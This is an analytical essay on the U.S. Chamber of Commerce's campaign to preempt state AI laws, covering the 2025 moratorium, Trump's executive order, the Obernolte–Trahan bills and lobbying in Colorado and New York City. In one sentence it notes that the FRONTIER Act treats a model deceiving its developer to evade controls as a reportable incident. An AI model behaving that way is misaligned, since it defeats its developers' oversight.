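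Colorado's replacement law is the best test so far of whether existing law is enough. After hearing years of complaints about the 2024 act, legislators removed the duty of care and the impact assessments, but they still included requirements that go beyond existing law. Companies must tell people in advance when an automated tool will help decide something important about them, explain an adverse result, and offer a human review to anyone who asks for one, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*. Only seven legislators in the two chambers voted against the replacement law.

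## What has the Chamber asked for, and what has Congress done?

The Chamber had objected to separate state AI rules for more than five years before Heather testified. In September 2019 it published ten principles for regulating AI, drafted with more than 50 member companies. One principle was that governments should "avoid creating a patchwork of AI policies at the subnational level." In the Chamber's announcement, *U.S. Chamber Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), Heather encouraged foreign governments to use the principles as a guide.

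The Chamber had already taken many of the positions in Heather's 2025 testimony. It had asked governments to look first at existing laws, to examine high-risk uses of AI more closely than low-risk ones, and never to make companies hand over source code or data sets. It had also asked governments to coordinate with one another, but had not asked Congress to override the states.

For a while the Chamber seemed to favor regulating AI. MediaPost's *Chamber Of Commerce Urges AI Regulation* reports that an AI commission the Chamber had set up said in 2023 that AI could harm privacy and personal liberties without reasonable protections, and that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy." In December 2024 Jordan Crenshaw, a senior vice president at the Chamber's technology center, welcomed the report of the House AI task force that Obernolte had chaired. He said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan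 House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the report matched the Chamber's call for a risk-based, sector-by-sector approach.

By the following spring, the Chamber was putting more emphasis on stopping states from regulating AI. On May 8, 2025, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke about AI regulation at a hearing. "Senator Cruz is right," Crenshaw said in a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025). He asked for a national policy instead of a patchwork of state regulations and offered to help with a bill Cruz was preparing. House committee staff published the moratorium three days later. Heather's answer to Obernolte was therefore consistent with what his colleagues were already saying, though asking for a national policy is different from asking for a ban on state regulation without one.

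### The full ten years

Heather had left the length of the ban in doubt, but on June 9 the Chamber wrote to the Senate's leaders that it strongly supported a ten-year moratorium. Five other national associations signed the letter, including the Meat Institute and the Independent Petroleum Association of America, along with business groups from 44 states. One of those groups was the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, from Colorado, whose law Heather had criticized.

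The signers told senators that a moratorium would give Congress time to consider and, "as necessary," adopt tailored regulations (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). The phrase "as necessary" means that the Chamber backed the full ten years whether or not Congress ever wrote a federal law. Three days earlier, Richards (2025), who directs policy at the Chamber's technology center, had presented the ban more as a step toward a federal law. He wrote that it would give Congress "breathing room" to write a federal framework, and he cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act as proof that Congress could pass AI laws.

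Richards also said that state attorneys general could still enforce consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against companies using AI. Obernolte read the House bill the same way, but the wording of its exemptions gave little support to that reading.

The letter added an argument that Heather had not made. A company selling one product nationwide may build it to satisfy the strictest state, so people in states with no AI law get the restricted product too. An employer in Idaho might have hiring software that lacks a feature because of a rule in Colorado, where Idaho residents cannot vote. This is a fair reason to want national rules, but the argument also weakens the claim about cost, because a company that can satisfy every state with one version of its product does not have to maintain fifty versions.

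The signers cited the Chamber's 2024 survey of small businesses, reporting that 25 percent of owners were not using AI tools because they were "concerned about legal or compliance issues." But those concerns may have been about copyright, customer data or federal law rather than state AI laws. Colorado's act, the only state law that Heather described, had not yet taken effect.

The Chamber's next survey was more relevant. Its pollster, Teneo Research, questioned 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees between June 6 and June 26, 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium. According to the technology news site TechInformed, 65 percent were concerned that fragmented regulation would raise their litigation and compliance costs. That is good evidence that small businesses dislike the idea of a patchwork of state laws, but it does not measure how much any of them had spent because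 of one.

### How the Senate tied the ban to broadband

Cruz had to rewrite the House's ban to get it through the Senate. The House had attached it to $500 million for federal computer systems. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group that supported the ban, thought this version was unlikely to survive the Byrd Rule, which limits non-budget measures. So Cruz's committee required states to observe the ban to get money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for extending high-speed internet. This gave the ban a clearer connection to the budget, because a state's choice would now affect federal spending.

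The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this approach. By the time she ruled in its favor again, the Senate Commerce Committee was describing the provision as an optional $500 million AI program for states. The committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* said that participating states could still enforce technology-neutral laws, including those on privacy and children's online safety.

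The House would have banned enforcement in every state, while the Senate's approach would have let a state keep its AI laws if it gave up the broadband money. California might have been willing to do that, but a poorer state with many homes still offline might not. The result could have been another patchwork, with AI laws surviving only in states that could afford to lose the money. The Chamber's letter, written four days after the committee released its draft, did not discuss the broadband condition.

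Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then proposed a compromise that would have halved the ban to five years. Calemine (2025), the chief lobbyist of the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, told senators that their amendment was worse than the original. He warned that it would stop people from using even long-standing common law, which judges develop case by case, if doing so put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on technology companies. For example, someone who sued a chatbot company for negligence might have to argue about how much the claim burdened the company. Calemine was campaigning against any ban, but he had found a real problem, because the amendment may have widened the ban's reach.

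The compromise failed, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At least one of the compromise's two sponsors must have voted with the majority. The margin probably overstates how many senators opposed preemption, since supporters had little to gain from defending a provision that was about to lose.

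The Chamber had not made the moratorium a condition of its support for the bill. Two days before the vote, Davis (2025) argued for the whole package in *Senate Key Vote Letter on One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, mainly because it would make tax cuts permanent. He mentioned "important regulatory reforms" but not AI.

### Trump's executive order

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, against state AI laws he considered excessive. A president cannot override state law on his own authority, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explained in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025), so the order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD money not needed for building networks, a smaller version of the Senate's broadband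 condition. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

Crenshaw commended Trump the same day but added, in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), that Congress still had to pass a federal framework to make a national policy permanent. He was right that the order could not do this alone, because the next president can revoke it and lawsuits, if they succeed, remove state laws one at a time.

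In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, gave a two-sentence response in *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026). He applauded Trump's vision of a single framework and looked forward to working with both parties, but did not say what the framework should require.

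The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby for technology companies, had meanwhile produced the kind of figure that Evans had asked Heather for. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the estimate rested on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

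### Federal duties for the largest developers

Obernolte and Trahan had taken opposite sides at Heather's hearing. On June 4, 2026, they released a draft bill together, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it paired limits on the states with federal rules.

The main duties would fall on companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each would have to publish a plan for judging whether its models posed a "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to cover how the company protects unreleased models from theft and responds to serious incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption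 of state laws* (2026).

In return, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office gave examples, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said state attorneys general would enforce the federal rules alongside the US attorney general, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure."

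The draft left alone state laws about how people use AI. A state could still have required an employer to test its hiring software for bias and to tell applicants about it, both of which the moratorium would have stopped. But the draft would have barred states from telling a developer how to build or document the underlying model.

Even this narrower exchange met resistance. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would keep states from dealing with new harms. House Democrats' AI commission declined to support the draft, saying in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment."

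The sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to publish information about their models, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, with lighter requirements for smaller developers, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Reportable incidents include the theft of a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). States could not add "new substantive obligations" for developers on the same subjects.

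On November 19, Trahan announced a change that removed much of what the industry wanted. Under what she calls "floor preemption," state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does would survive, so developers would get a national minimum but not a single national rule. For example, if the federal rule gave developers three days to report an incident, a state could add a one-day deadline, which the bill as introduced would have blocked. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

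### What the Chamber would accept

Marty Durbin, the Chamber's senior vice president for policy, testified before the same subcommittee as Heather on June 30, 2026, less than four weeks after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. He did not mention the draft in his written statement, although he praised four other pending bills.

Durbin asked Congress to enact a national AI framework and was more specific than Heather about what it might contain. In *Marty Durbin Written Testimony* (2026), he said the law should not treat a tool for routine business analysis like one that helps decide who gets health care, housing or a job. He wrote that "more targeted safeguards may be appropriate" for high-impact uses if AI causes a new kind of harm and existing law offers no remedy, and he gave the TAKE IT DOWN Act as an example.

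That test would be hard to pass. Durbin also said that existing laws against discrimination were effective tools for dealing with AI, so a biased hiring tool would probably not count as a new harm without a remedy. It is less clear how he would judge a rule that applicants must be told when software has screened them, since without that notice they may not know to use those laws.

On privacy, the Chamber has been willing to accept federal rules in exchange for preempting state ones. Durbin urged Congress to pass the SECURE Data Act, which would let people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold on them, and opt out of some automated decisions. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. States could no longer make or enforce their own rules on the matters the bill covers. TechInformed reported that California's privacy agency opposes the bill because it would take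 away protections that state laws give more than 100 million Americans, and that the agency wants Congress to set "a floor, not a ceiling."

The Chamber accepts federal duties in exchange for preemption, but it has endorsed a particular set of duties only for privacy. For AI, it has agreed to the idea of a framework with some safeguards and left Congress to decide what they should be. The Obernolte–Trahan bills may offer most of the Chamber's members too little, because the bills' duties and preemption both concern a handful of large developers. A retailer that uses hiring software in ten states would still have to follow ten states' laws.

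### Lobbying Colorado and New York City

While Congress deliberated, the Chamber also worked on state and local rules. Colorado's attorney general had drafted rules to carry out the state's new laws on automated decisions and chatbots, both due to apply from January 2027. In October 2026, Crenshaw (2026) responded with *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asking for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations," but Crenshaw replied that such a promise is not binding. He also asked the state to publish an estimate of compliance costs. Seventeen months earlier, Heather had told Evans that he knew of no good figures for Colorado.

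In New York City, the Chamber objected to much of a package of ten AI bills. One bill would require outside validation of AI systems before companies could sell or use them. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, the Chamber's Tomkowitz (2026) warned that this could amount to advance approval, even for low-risk tools. The requirement is an example of the "permission culture" that Fry had asked Heather about. Tomkowitz also opposed letting individuals sue and paying bounties to whistleblowers, but supported emergency planning and protection for employees who report safety concerns in good faith.

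Two of Tomkowitz's suggestions are hard to reconcile with Heather's testimony. He told the council to consider whether its bills were necessary now that New York State had its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, which meant using one state's AI law to argue against further local ones. He also proposed replacing advance approval with "a risk-based assessment and documentation framework" limited to high-risk uses. That sounds a lot like the impact assessments that Heather had called an echo of Europe. Tomkowitz was offering it as the lesser evil, as lobbyists usually do, but the offer suggests that the Chamber can accept such duties when the alternative is worse.

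### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won a majority in the House in November 2026 and take control in January. Republicans will then be unable to pass preemption through a budget bill with only their own votes, as they tried in 2025. Any bill the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished, including the FRONTIER Act, will have to be reintroduced.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by September. That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who had sponsored an amendment to strike the moratorium, has her own framework for the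 most advanced AI. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws.

Preemption proposals now include much stricter requirements for AI companies than when Heather testified. The House moratorium would have imposed none. A year later, the proposals included audits and public safety plans, and the Senate negotiators would add a federal power to keep a model off the market, which is stricter than anything Heather described in Colorado's law. Trahan's latest version would give companies less uniformity in return.

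In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections will not end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. That seems plausible, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has asked for a light standard that displaces state laws. A federal floor would not give the Chamber the national consistency that Durbin asked for, and a Democratic House is unlikely to provide that without stronger duties than the Chamber has so far endorsed.
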